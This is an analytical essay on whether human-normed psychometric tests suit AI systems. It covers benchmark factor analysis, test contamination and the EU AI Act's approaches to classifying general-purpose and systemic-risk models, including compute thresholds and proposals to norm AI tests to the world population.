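Most direct tests of measurement invariance have used personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into five traits as people's answers do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports similar failures in later studies. These results are only indirectly relevant to ability tests, where agreeing with everything earns no points, but they do show that a model can get a normal-looking score on a human test without the score having its usual meaning.

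Human norms also assume that the test is given in a standard way, which is hard to define for a model. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and note that it often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode. More thinking time might raise the model's reasoning score but lower its speed score, so the choice of mode can affect the scores for individual abilities as well as the total.

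### Memorized questions and outdated norms

A percentile on an intelligence test is valid only if the test-taker has not seen the questions before. Language models learn from internet text, which may include published tests and their answers, and developers sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the questions on a 40-question test and has also memorized the answers to 10. It will get about 28 right instead of 24. If people average 24 with a standard deviation of 5, memorization has raised the model from the 50th percentile to the 79th.

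Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones, and they keep their Raven's puzzles private. But many of the benchmarks they name are public, including the ones for deduction and theory of mind. Rewording a question also makes it slightly different from the one the human sample answered, so after enough changes a tester would need new human results.

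Norms go out of date even when the questions stay secret. During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries by roughly three IQ points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Test publishers periodically give a revised test to a new sample and reset the average to 100. Scored against 20-year-old norms, an average person might get 106, which is at about the 66th percentile. An AI system with the same score would appear to outperform about two thirds of people when it only matched the median. The trend has slowed or reversed in some countries, so subtracting three points per decade does not reliably correct for old norms.

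IQ norms also compare people with others of their own age, because performance on many of the tests declines in later life. An AI system has no age, so a rule based on IQ would have to specify an age group for comparison, along with the edition of the test and the date of its norms.

### Whether abilities are related in models as they are in people

Several researchers have applied factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, although more than half of the scores were missing. Eight of the benchmarks had enough overlapping scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. So models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, as Spearman found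 for people.

The table shows how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor accounts for in each analysis. For human tests, that share is typically 40 to 60 percent.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Krakauer reports | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
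| Krakauer, models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, the same models after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, after September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline in the last three rows to specialization. In 2023 most developers built larger models in much the same way, so all scores rose together. Later some trained models to reason at length, which helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts. The explanation is plausible, but the 64 percent comes from only four models, which Krakauer says are too few to confirm a second factor. Krakauer also says the small samples make the results provisional.

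Krakauer also finds that the correlations become mostly negative once the general factor is removed, and infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The pattern among particular pairs of benchmarks may still be informative.

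A general factor could have a different cause in AI models than in people, so even a strong one may not justify giving an AI system a single intelligence score. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a proxy for model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the benchmark results better than ordinary factor analysis did. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor reflected achievement (acquired knowledge and skill) and found little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

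The choice of benchmarks also limits what these studies can show. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) interprets its 75 percent figure partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Krakauer's core set covers general knowledge, mathematics, science and code, but not hearing or long-term memory. Even a broader set would miss a weakness that every model shared, because factor analysis relies on differences between test-takers. If all models scored zero for memory storage, those scores would not correlate with anything. Models can therefore have a strong general factor and still be far above people in some abilities and far below them in others.

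### The case for AI-specific tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the arm has no pulse. Evidence from attitude tests supports their conclusion. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, with some correlations being negative.

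Sühr and colleagues would instead develop tests based on how AI systems differ from one another. Researchers can run experiments on a model that would be impossible with a person, such as repeating a question with the answers in a different order or controlling what the model has learned. Choosing a population of models is difficult, however. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, and new models could make any sample obsolete within months. An AI-specific test would also have no human percentiles, so a rule based on such a test would need a criterion or a comparison with other models.

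Defenders of human batteries can answer that such tests are useful without any claim about human traits. Khoja and Hiscott use theirs to find which abilities a system lacks and estimate how hard each will be to supply. Whether a system can recall a phone number after two days is a fact about its behaviour, even if its memory works nothing like a person's. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible if the battery is treated as a list of tasks. The objection is to treating success on those tasks as proof of a general human-like ability that would predict success at other tasks.

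This favours basing a legal threshold on individual tasks rather than the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they define an AI that could engineer a pandemic, or one that could attack power grids, separately from AGI because either might arrive first. A rule against those dangers that applied only at 100 percent on the battery could leave out a dangerous system that lacked only the one point given for musical judgement.

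## The EU study on human-normed thresholds for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", a category that depends on what a model can do. These companies must document each model, summarize its training data for the public and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must do them.

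Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose answering both questions with human-normed scales, which define each level of ability by how few people can do the tasks. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Their proposal is not the Commission's position, and they leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, a co-author, also worked on Romero and colleagues' later proposal to give each AI capability its own human scale.

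### Four domains out of fourteen

Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities that two of the researchers had earlier helped adapt from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory for use with AI. They select the four they consider most relevant to the Act's definition and split two of those, so each model gets six scores.

| Domain | What it covers | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention and search | Finding the relevant items in a stream of information | 1 |
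| Comprehension and expression | Understanding ideas; putting ideas into words or another medium | 2 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalizing from examples and learning from instructions | 1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing conclusions from rules; working with numbers | 2 |

The study leaves out memory, planning, social interaction and judging one's own confidence, among other abilities, on the grounds that a model can be general-purpose without mastering everything. A model that cannot control a body, for example, can still do most office work. The study acknowledges that a different selection would be defensible.

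A model needs to show competence in only one medium, so a text model doesn't have to pass an audio test. The model takes the tests without human help, using settings and tools that the evaluators fix in advance. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of tools to policymakers.

### From answers to ability levels

The tests come from ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, a set of more than 16,000 questions that its developers collected from existing benchmarks. Each question has a demand level for every ability, a rating of how much of that ability the question requires. A question that depends on one sentence in a long report might require a lot of attention and search but hardly any arithmetic. Language models assign the ratings using written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked a sample.

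To measure a model's quantitative reasoning, the evaluators group the questions by how much of it they require. They discard any question that demands more of some other ability, because a model might fail it for lack of that ability instead. Then they calculate the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability score is the point at which this rate falls to 50 percent. If a model answers 70 percent of level 3 questions and 40 percent of level 4 questions correctly, a straight line between the two rates crosses 50 percent at a score of about 3.7.

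Burden and colleagues describe a scale on which doubling the demand halves the log odds of success. Taken literally, this rule would give no ability level to report, because success would never fall to 50 percent. The log odds are zero at that point, and repeatedly halving a positive number never brings it to zero. Burden and colleagues may have meant that the odds halve, in which case success would eventually fall to 50 percent.

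A question's demand levels help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Burden and colleagues report scores of 0.85 or higher for a statistical predictor that uses these levels and the model's past results. This means that, given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the predictor assigns the first a higher chance of a correct answer at least 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the levels track what is difficult for models, but a scale could do that without matching what is difficult for people.

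Burden and colleagues recommend calibrating the scale to people as a further step, but had not done so. Level *l* would mean that 1 person in 10ˡ succeeds, so 1 person in 10 could answer a level 1 question and 1 in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Romero and colleagues have since tried to calibrate such levels on human data.

Even a calibrated level would not correspond exactly to a percentile. If 1 person in 1,000 can answer each level 3 question, the rank of a model that gets half of them right depends on whether the same people can answer them all. If so, the model ranks roughly with the top 1 in 1,000. If different people succeed on different questions, perhaps nobody gets half right, and the model outscores everyone. The level guarantees only that at most 1 person in 500 can answer half or more, because a larger share would raise the average success rate above 1 in 1,000.

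### Why a single human average is not enough

Burden and colleagues reject the simpler method of comparing a model's accuracy with the average human accuracy on the same benchmark, mainly because an average doesn't show how widely people's scores vary. They imagine two benchmarks on which people average 50 percent. Everyone scores exactly 50 percent on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that reaches three quarters of the human average scores 37.5 percent on both. It does worse than every human on the first benchmark but better than more than a third of them on the second.

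They also object to averaging a model's accuracy over several benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a random guess is right, so the same percentage can stand for very different abilities. Gains over a baseline are also hard to compare, because 10 points mean more when the baseline is 90 percent than when it is 30. Published human results come from a mixture of experts and non-experts and often don't include results for individual questions.

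These are good reasons to collect the whole distribution of human results, but researchers still have to decide whose results to collect. Burden and colleagues suggest that people with advanced education may suit tests of scientific reasoning, while a broader sample may suit tests of language comprehension. That is sensible for each test on its own. But if 1 in 100 scientists can do a level 2 reasoning task and 1 in 100 adults can do a level 2 reading task, the two levels are not comparable, and averaging them would bring back the problem the common scale was supposed to solve. A regulator that wanted to combine domains would need one population for all of them.

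### Counting people who almost never succeed

Calibrating the lower levels is fairly cheap. Burden and colleagues estimate that it would take a few hundred questions per domain, each answered by dozens of people recruited through an online platform such as Prolific. The cost rises tenfold with each level. They say a naive approach to confirming that 1 person in 100,000 can do a task would require testing on the order of 100,000 people, which they call infeasible.

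Even a sample of 100,000 people would not really settle it, because it would contain one success on average and would have a 37 percent chance of containing none.

| Level | People who succeed | Sample for one expected success | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample for 100 expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
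| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 million |

The last column gives the success rate to within about 10 percent. With only one success among 100,000 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 4 million, or from level 4.3 to level 6.6.

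Guessing makes rare ability even harder to measure. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks in ADeLe, offers ten answers to each question. If 100,000 people guessed at random, about 10,000 would be right, give or take 95, so one person who knew the answer would be impossible to detect. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because an easy question with the wrong answer marked as correct looks like one that almost nobody can do.

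Burden and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid such samples. One is to test people on questions of middling difficulty, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the harder levels. But curves that match in the middle can differ widely at the hard end. Suppose that questions get harder in equal steps, that half of people answer the easiest ones correctly and that 1 in 10 correctly answer those one step up. A logistic curve and a normal curve can both pass through those two points. Two steps further on, 1 person in 730 would succeed under the logistic curve and 1 in 17,000 under the normal curve. That would put the same question at level 2.9 or level 4.2, on either side of a cut-off at 4. With several thousand answers to the questions in between, researchers could tell these two curves apart, but other curves with different tails would still fit.

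Another suggestion is to have language models pick out the questions that look extremely hard, and show only those to human experts. This saves the experts' time, but it doesn't produce a success rate for any population. It also relies on language models to rate difficulty in a test of language models, and their ratings may differ from people's.

The most promising idea is to recruit people who are likely to succeed. Burden and colleagues say that this biases the sample but can at least confirm that someone can do the task. If researchers knew how common such people were, it could also give a minimum success rate for all adults. Suppose that specialists make up 1 in 10,000 adults and that 40 out of 100 specialists tested solve a problem. Testing those 100 people is enough to show that at least 1 in 25,000 adults can solve it. But this figure leaves out non-specialists. If just 1 in 10,000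 of them could also solve the problem, the true rate would be about 1 in 7,000, and no affordable sample would reveal the difference. The method therefore works best for skills that people rarely acquire outside a profession, such as reading brain scans, and worst for puzzles.

How much this matters depends on where the cut-off is set. If "competently" means about as well as an ordinary person, the regulator needs to know only which tasks half of people can do, and a few hundred participants would be plenty.

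### Averages and cut-offs

Burden and colleagues tried their method on 15 language models. They compared the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the domain scores. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The table includes ten of the models. Its last column gives the highest cut-off each model meets, out of those tested from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

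| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest tested cut-off met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 5.00 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
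| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.50 |

The choice of average hardly matters for these models, because the same ones qualify under all three averages at every cut-off in the tested range. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest the arithmetic mean, which is the easiest to understand.

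That result depends on the models scoring fairly evenly across these four domains. A model that scored 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5, so it would pass a threshold of 3.5 only under the arithmetic mean. The four domains also leave out long-term memory, in which GPT-5 scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. Including a domain like that would push the three averages much further apart.

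Changing the cut-off has a far larger effect. Eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.5, five at 3.75, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5.

Burden and colleagues favor 4.0 as an example of a well-justified reference point. They say it captures the models that users and experts intuitively regard as general-purpose, and name GPT-4o as one that qualifies. But in their own table, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three averages (3.90, 3.87 and 3.84). The error matters because GPT-4o is their only example of a model that the cut-off correctly admits. To include it, the cut-off would have to be 3.90 or lower on the arithmetic mean.

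A cut-off of 4.0 would also fit badly with Recital 98 of the Act, which says that models should count as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, would not qualify, and neither would GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind the early versions of ChatGPT. The cut-off would have to be about 1.6 to include Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters. Burden and colleagues chose to examine cut-offs between 3 and 4 for a policy reason, to limit how many models would count, rather than because of what "competently" means.

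How these numbers relate to human ability is also unclear. Burden and colleagues give "a human-normed score of 50%" as an example of a threshold when they introduce the aggregation rules. If that means tasks that half of people can do, it is about level 0.3 on the calibrated scale, and all 15 models would pass, since the weakest is at 0.57. A cut-off of 4 on the same scale would mean tasks that 1 person in 10,000 can do. Yet they describe level 3 as "intermediate" and level 4.5 as "well above average", which are odd descriptions of tasks that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 32,000 people, respectively, can do.

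This is probably because the tested scores come from the rubrics, and nobody had yet calibrated them on people. Until somebody does, "4.0" is a position on a scale of question difficulty, and a law that used it would set a criterion-referenced threshold even if its drafters intended a comparison with humans.

### Counting passes instead of averaging

A regulator could instead give each domain its own pass mark and count the passes. Burden and colleagues found that if a model had to pass in every domain, the number of qualifying models fell quickly as the pass mark rose. Requiring fewer passes allowed models with one weak spot to qualify. Several models had scores so close together that changing the required number by one changed whether they qualified. The report suggests requiring about three domains out of four, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

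The sensitivity analysis counts all six scores separately, although they cover only four domains. A model that passed only the two comprehension scores and the two reasoning scores would meet a rule requiring four scores but fail one requiring three domains. The law would have to specify whether it counts scores or domains, and whether a domain with two scores requires a pass in both.

Burden and colleagues also warn that providers could exploit pass marks by making small changes to scores near the threshold, whichever rule the regulator picks. To avoid the duties, a company would need to lower its model's score only slightly, and only in the domain where the model was closest to failing.

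### High-impact capabilities and the moving frontier

The Act identifies the most powerful models by comparing them with other AI models. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

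A companion study for the Joint Research Centre shows how a regulator could measure this without testing people. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences among the models. With benchmark results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the weights were 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. Subtracting 5.25 from the weighted sum sets the average model's score at about zero. The resulting score accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the standardized results. Once their spreads are taken into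 account, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, so a plain average would give much the same ranking.

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. With GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off is 0.99 and nine of the 33 models qualify. Mistral Large falls 0.05 short, and scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was. When they removed any one benchmark, about 96 percent of model pairs stayed in the same order. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a model close to the cut-off can gain or lose its legal status by changing places with just one other model.

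Their data also show that a badly run test can give misleading scores. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its time, came third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Llama-2-7b has 73 percent on MATH-level-5, well above GPT-4o's 48, which can hardly be right. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known failures, and say that a real one would have to be much more rigorous. A provider might also make its model underperform on purpose, though Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a low score to hurt the provider's reputation with customers. They propose that if the authority gets a substantially better score using the same method, the authority's score should count.

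This approach avoids the sampling problem, because testing 33 models is easier than recruiting 100,000 people. It can also still distinguish between models after all of them have outscored every human. But the level of ability needed to qualify is not fixed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and said in July 2025 that a newer model such as o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would already be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. If the reference were o1-preview, which is in their data, only two of the nine models would still qualify, and the other seven would lose their extra duties even though they were no less capable than before.

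That may be what the legislators wanted, if they were worried about unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but it is a poor fit for a fixed danger. If a certain level of skill in biology lets a model help someone make a weapon, the danger doesn't go away when better models come out. A human-normed level, or a list of specific tasks, would stay the same as models improved.

### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

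In practice, the Act relies mostly on a different measure, the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which can be before training begins. Benchmarks can't give such early warning, and a company can't lower the operation count by having the model answer badly.

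The drawback is that computation measures what goes into a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm, and recommends using it to decide which models deserve a closer look. In Burden and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-405B scored lower on ADeLe than a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, even though Llama's training computation was well above the limit. They estimate training computation at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

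According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can try to rebut the Act's presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

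Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, it becomes more demanding as they improve, while the threshold of 10²⁵ operations stays the same until the Commission amends it. The gap between the two has been growing. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Many of those would presumably be some way behind the most advanced models.

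### What the Commission adopted

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the six-operations formula, 10²³ operations are enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft had proposed 10²² operations. The Commission did not use Burden and colleagues' method, although it drew on the expert group to which they belonged. It says in the guidelines that a precise list of capabilities and tasks is not feasible. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the AI Office, which oversees these models within the Commission, considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably.

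The Commission gives practical reasons for this choice. Many small companies have to work out whether the law applies to them, and a provider can estimate its training computation fairly easily. Burden and colleagues' method would instead require thousands of test questions and a human sample that doesn't exist yet. The guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks in future.

The guidelines still leave open whether a given model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations is exempt if, exceptionally, it can't, and a model trained with fewer is covered if it can. The guidelines' examples are easy to classify, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A small model that writes well, codes passably and fails at most reasoning would be harder to classify, and the guidelines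 offer no test of competence for it. Burden and colleagues' scales would be most useful for cases like this, which are few enough for careful testing. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision in a disputed case.

Mistakes have had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

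Since mid-2025 the political argument has been about the amount of computation, not human ability. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that by the end of that July, France and Germany had pushed for a limit higher than 10²⁵ to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the limit among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Parliament and the member states amended the Act that spring, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the limit at 10²⁵. *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, says that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

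## Norming AI tests to the world population

Burden and colleagues proposed a scale for the EU but did not calibrate it. Romero and colleagues attempt to calibrate it, using everyone alive as the reference population.

Psychologists have long criticized their own field for studying mostly people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. The samples in AI research are often narrower still. Recruiting and testing a random sample of humanity would solve the problem, but it would be extremely expensive. Romero and colleagues instead start with the results of existing tests and ask language models to estimate how the rest of the world's population would have done.

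### Whom the five data sets leave out

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PISA, a survey of school skills | 15-year-olds in grade 7 or above, in 57 countries | 64 | Adults, younger children, 15-year-olds out of school |
| TIMSS, a survey of school mathematics and science | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 | Adults, children out of school |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | In the original sample, nearly 97,000 people with a mean age of 26, mostly students and about three quarters in the United States | 25 | Children under 14, most people outside rich countries |
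| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British residents, recruited between the ages of 40 and 69 | 13 | Everyone under 40 or outside Britain |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of language models | 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78 | 401 | Children, everyone in other countries |

Pooling these samples would not represent the world population, even though some of them are very large. None includes children younger than about nine. ICAR's participants came from 199 countries, but so few lived outside the United States that adults from India, Nigeria or Indonesia barely appear. People who never went to school are largely absent from all five samples. The questions are also limited to those that can be answered without a picture.

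### How a language model adjusts a success rate

Survey researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. Women made up 66 percent of ICAR's original sample. If 50 percent of women and 60 percent of men solved a puzzle, the success rate in the sample would be 53.4 percent, and giving the sexes equal weight would correct it to 55 percent.

Reweighting can't account for groups that are entirely absent from a sample. PISA doesn't test 60-year-olds, for example, so reweighting its results can't show how many of them could answer a question. Romero and colleagues estimate the missing results using what a language model has learned about human populations.

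One PISA question gives a formula relating the length of a man's pace to the number of steps he takes per minute, and asks for the walking speed of someone whose paces are 0.80 metres long (112 steps a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour). Only 19 percent of the students got it right. The language model receives the question, this success rate, and a description of the test and the students, along with instructions to consider the world's age distribution, health, access to education, how much people forget after leaving school, and how mental abilities change over a lifetime. It then estimates the chance that a random person from the 2025 world population would answer correctly, and gives its reasons.

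Romero and colleagues worded each request 27 ways to keep any one phrasing from skewing the results. They used five models: GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3.

### Better than no adjustment on one test, worse on another

Nobody knows the true success rate for the world, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on samples whose overall success rate was known. They gave the models the rate for part of a sample, such as its younger members or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the whole sample. An obvious alternative is to use the part's unadjusted rate as the estimate for the whole.

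| Test | Mean error, unadjusted | Mean error, adjusted | Correlation with the truth, unadjusted | Correlation with the truth, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAR | 0.068 | 0.030 to 0.043 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| PISA | Not reported | 0.087 to 0.112 | Not reported | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| TIMSS | 0.129 | 0.121 to 0.164 | 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

On ICAR, adjustment reduced the average error from about 7 percentage points to 3 or 4. On TIMSS, three of the five models increased the error, and all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted rates did. Ranking questions in the wrong order damages a difficulty scale more than misestimating every question by the same amount.

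The TIMSS correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the unadjusted figure averages a separate correlation for each country, while the adjusted figures appear to pool all the predictions. But a breakdown by country supports the same conclusion. Romero and colleagues found two clusters of countries. The adjusted correlation was about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in the one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. In the second cluster, the models' estimates were almost unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

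Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data increases, and they expect better models to do better. They may be right, but most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best. Going from a sample to the world population is also a much larger extrapolation than those they tested, in which the smaller group was always part of the larger one and everyone in both had taken the test.

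The models' estimates for the world differ widely. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the success rates in the samples by 17 percentage points on average and Grok's by 34, so the two models' estimates must have differed from each other by at least 17 points on average. On the UK Biobank questions, the same calculation gives at least 23 points. A correct estimate for the world should differ from the rate among students, although Romero and colleagues list the gaps between world estimates and sample results as errors. Nobody knows which model's estimates were closer to the true rates for the world.

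In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics. The average rank correlation between the estimates and students' actual results was only 0.28. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the human data, so averaging several models would not remove the error, and the advanced models tended to overestimate students. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a reading and writing test for college admission. GPT-5 labeled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labeled fewer than 5 percent of them correctly, compared with 43 percent for the older GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues suspect a "curse of knowledge", in which a model can't identify what people struggle with because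 it finds everything easy.

Both studies gave the models a harder task than Romero and colleagues did, because the models had no human success rate to start from. An observed rate for students is a good basis for estimating how other students would do, but a weaker one for estimating how retired farmers would do. If models overestimate the ability of people nobody has tested, they will rate tasks as too easy. An AI system that could do those tasks would then seem closer to ordinary people in ability than it was, and a threshold would take effect too late.

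A regulator that wanted to use this method could first give moderately difficult questions to a few hundred people in several countries missing from the data. If the adjusted rates predicted their results no better than the unadjusted ones, the regulator would have no reason to trust the adjustment for the rest of the world.

### From success rates to levels

Romero and colleagues convert a success rate into a level with a logarithm. If a share *p* of the world's people can do a task, its level L satisfies

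p = B^(−L)

where B is the base of the scale, which was 10 in Burden and colleagues' proposal.

On a base-10 scale, a small average error can hide a large mistake about a hard task. An error of 3 percentage points matters little if half of people succeed. But if only 0.1 percent succeed and the estimate is 3.1 percent, the same error moves the task from level 3 to level 1.5.

The ADeLe rubrics, which the EU study also used, assume a base of 10 for every ability. To check this, Romero and colleagues compared the rubric levels with the difficulty implied by the estimated world success rates. For each ability, they kept the questions on which its level was the highest or tied for highest, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level, and fitted a straight line. A line with slope *m* implies a base of 10ᵐ, so a slope of 1 would match the assumed base. The fitted bases ranged from barely above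 1 to 32.

| Ability | Fitted base | People who succeed at level 4, from the base alone | People who succeed at level 4, from the whole fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume (how long a task takes a competent person) | 32 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 89,000 |
| Attention and search | 17 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 1,400 |
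| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 21 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 71 |

About 1 person in a million therefore reaches level 4 in volume, but 1 in 600 to 700 reaches it in knowledge, depending on whether the base is rounded to 5. In comprehension, level 4 is hardly an achievement. Averaging levels across abilities, as Burden and colleagues suggest, would treat a level 4 in any of the three as equivalent.

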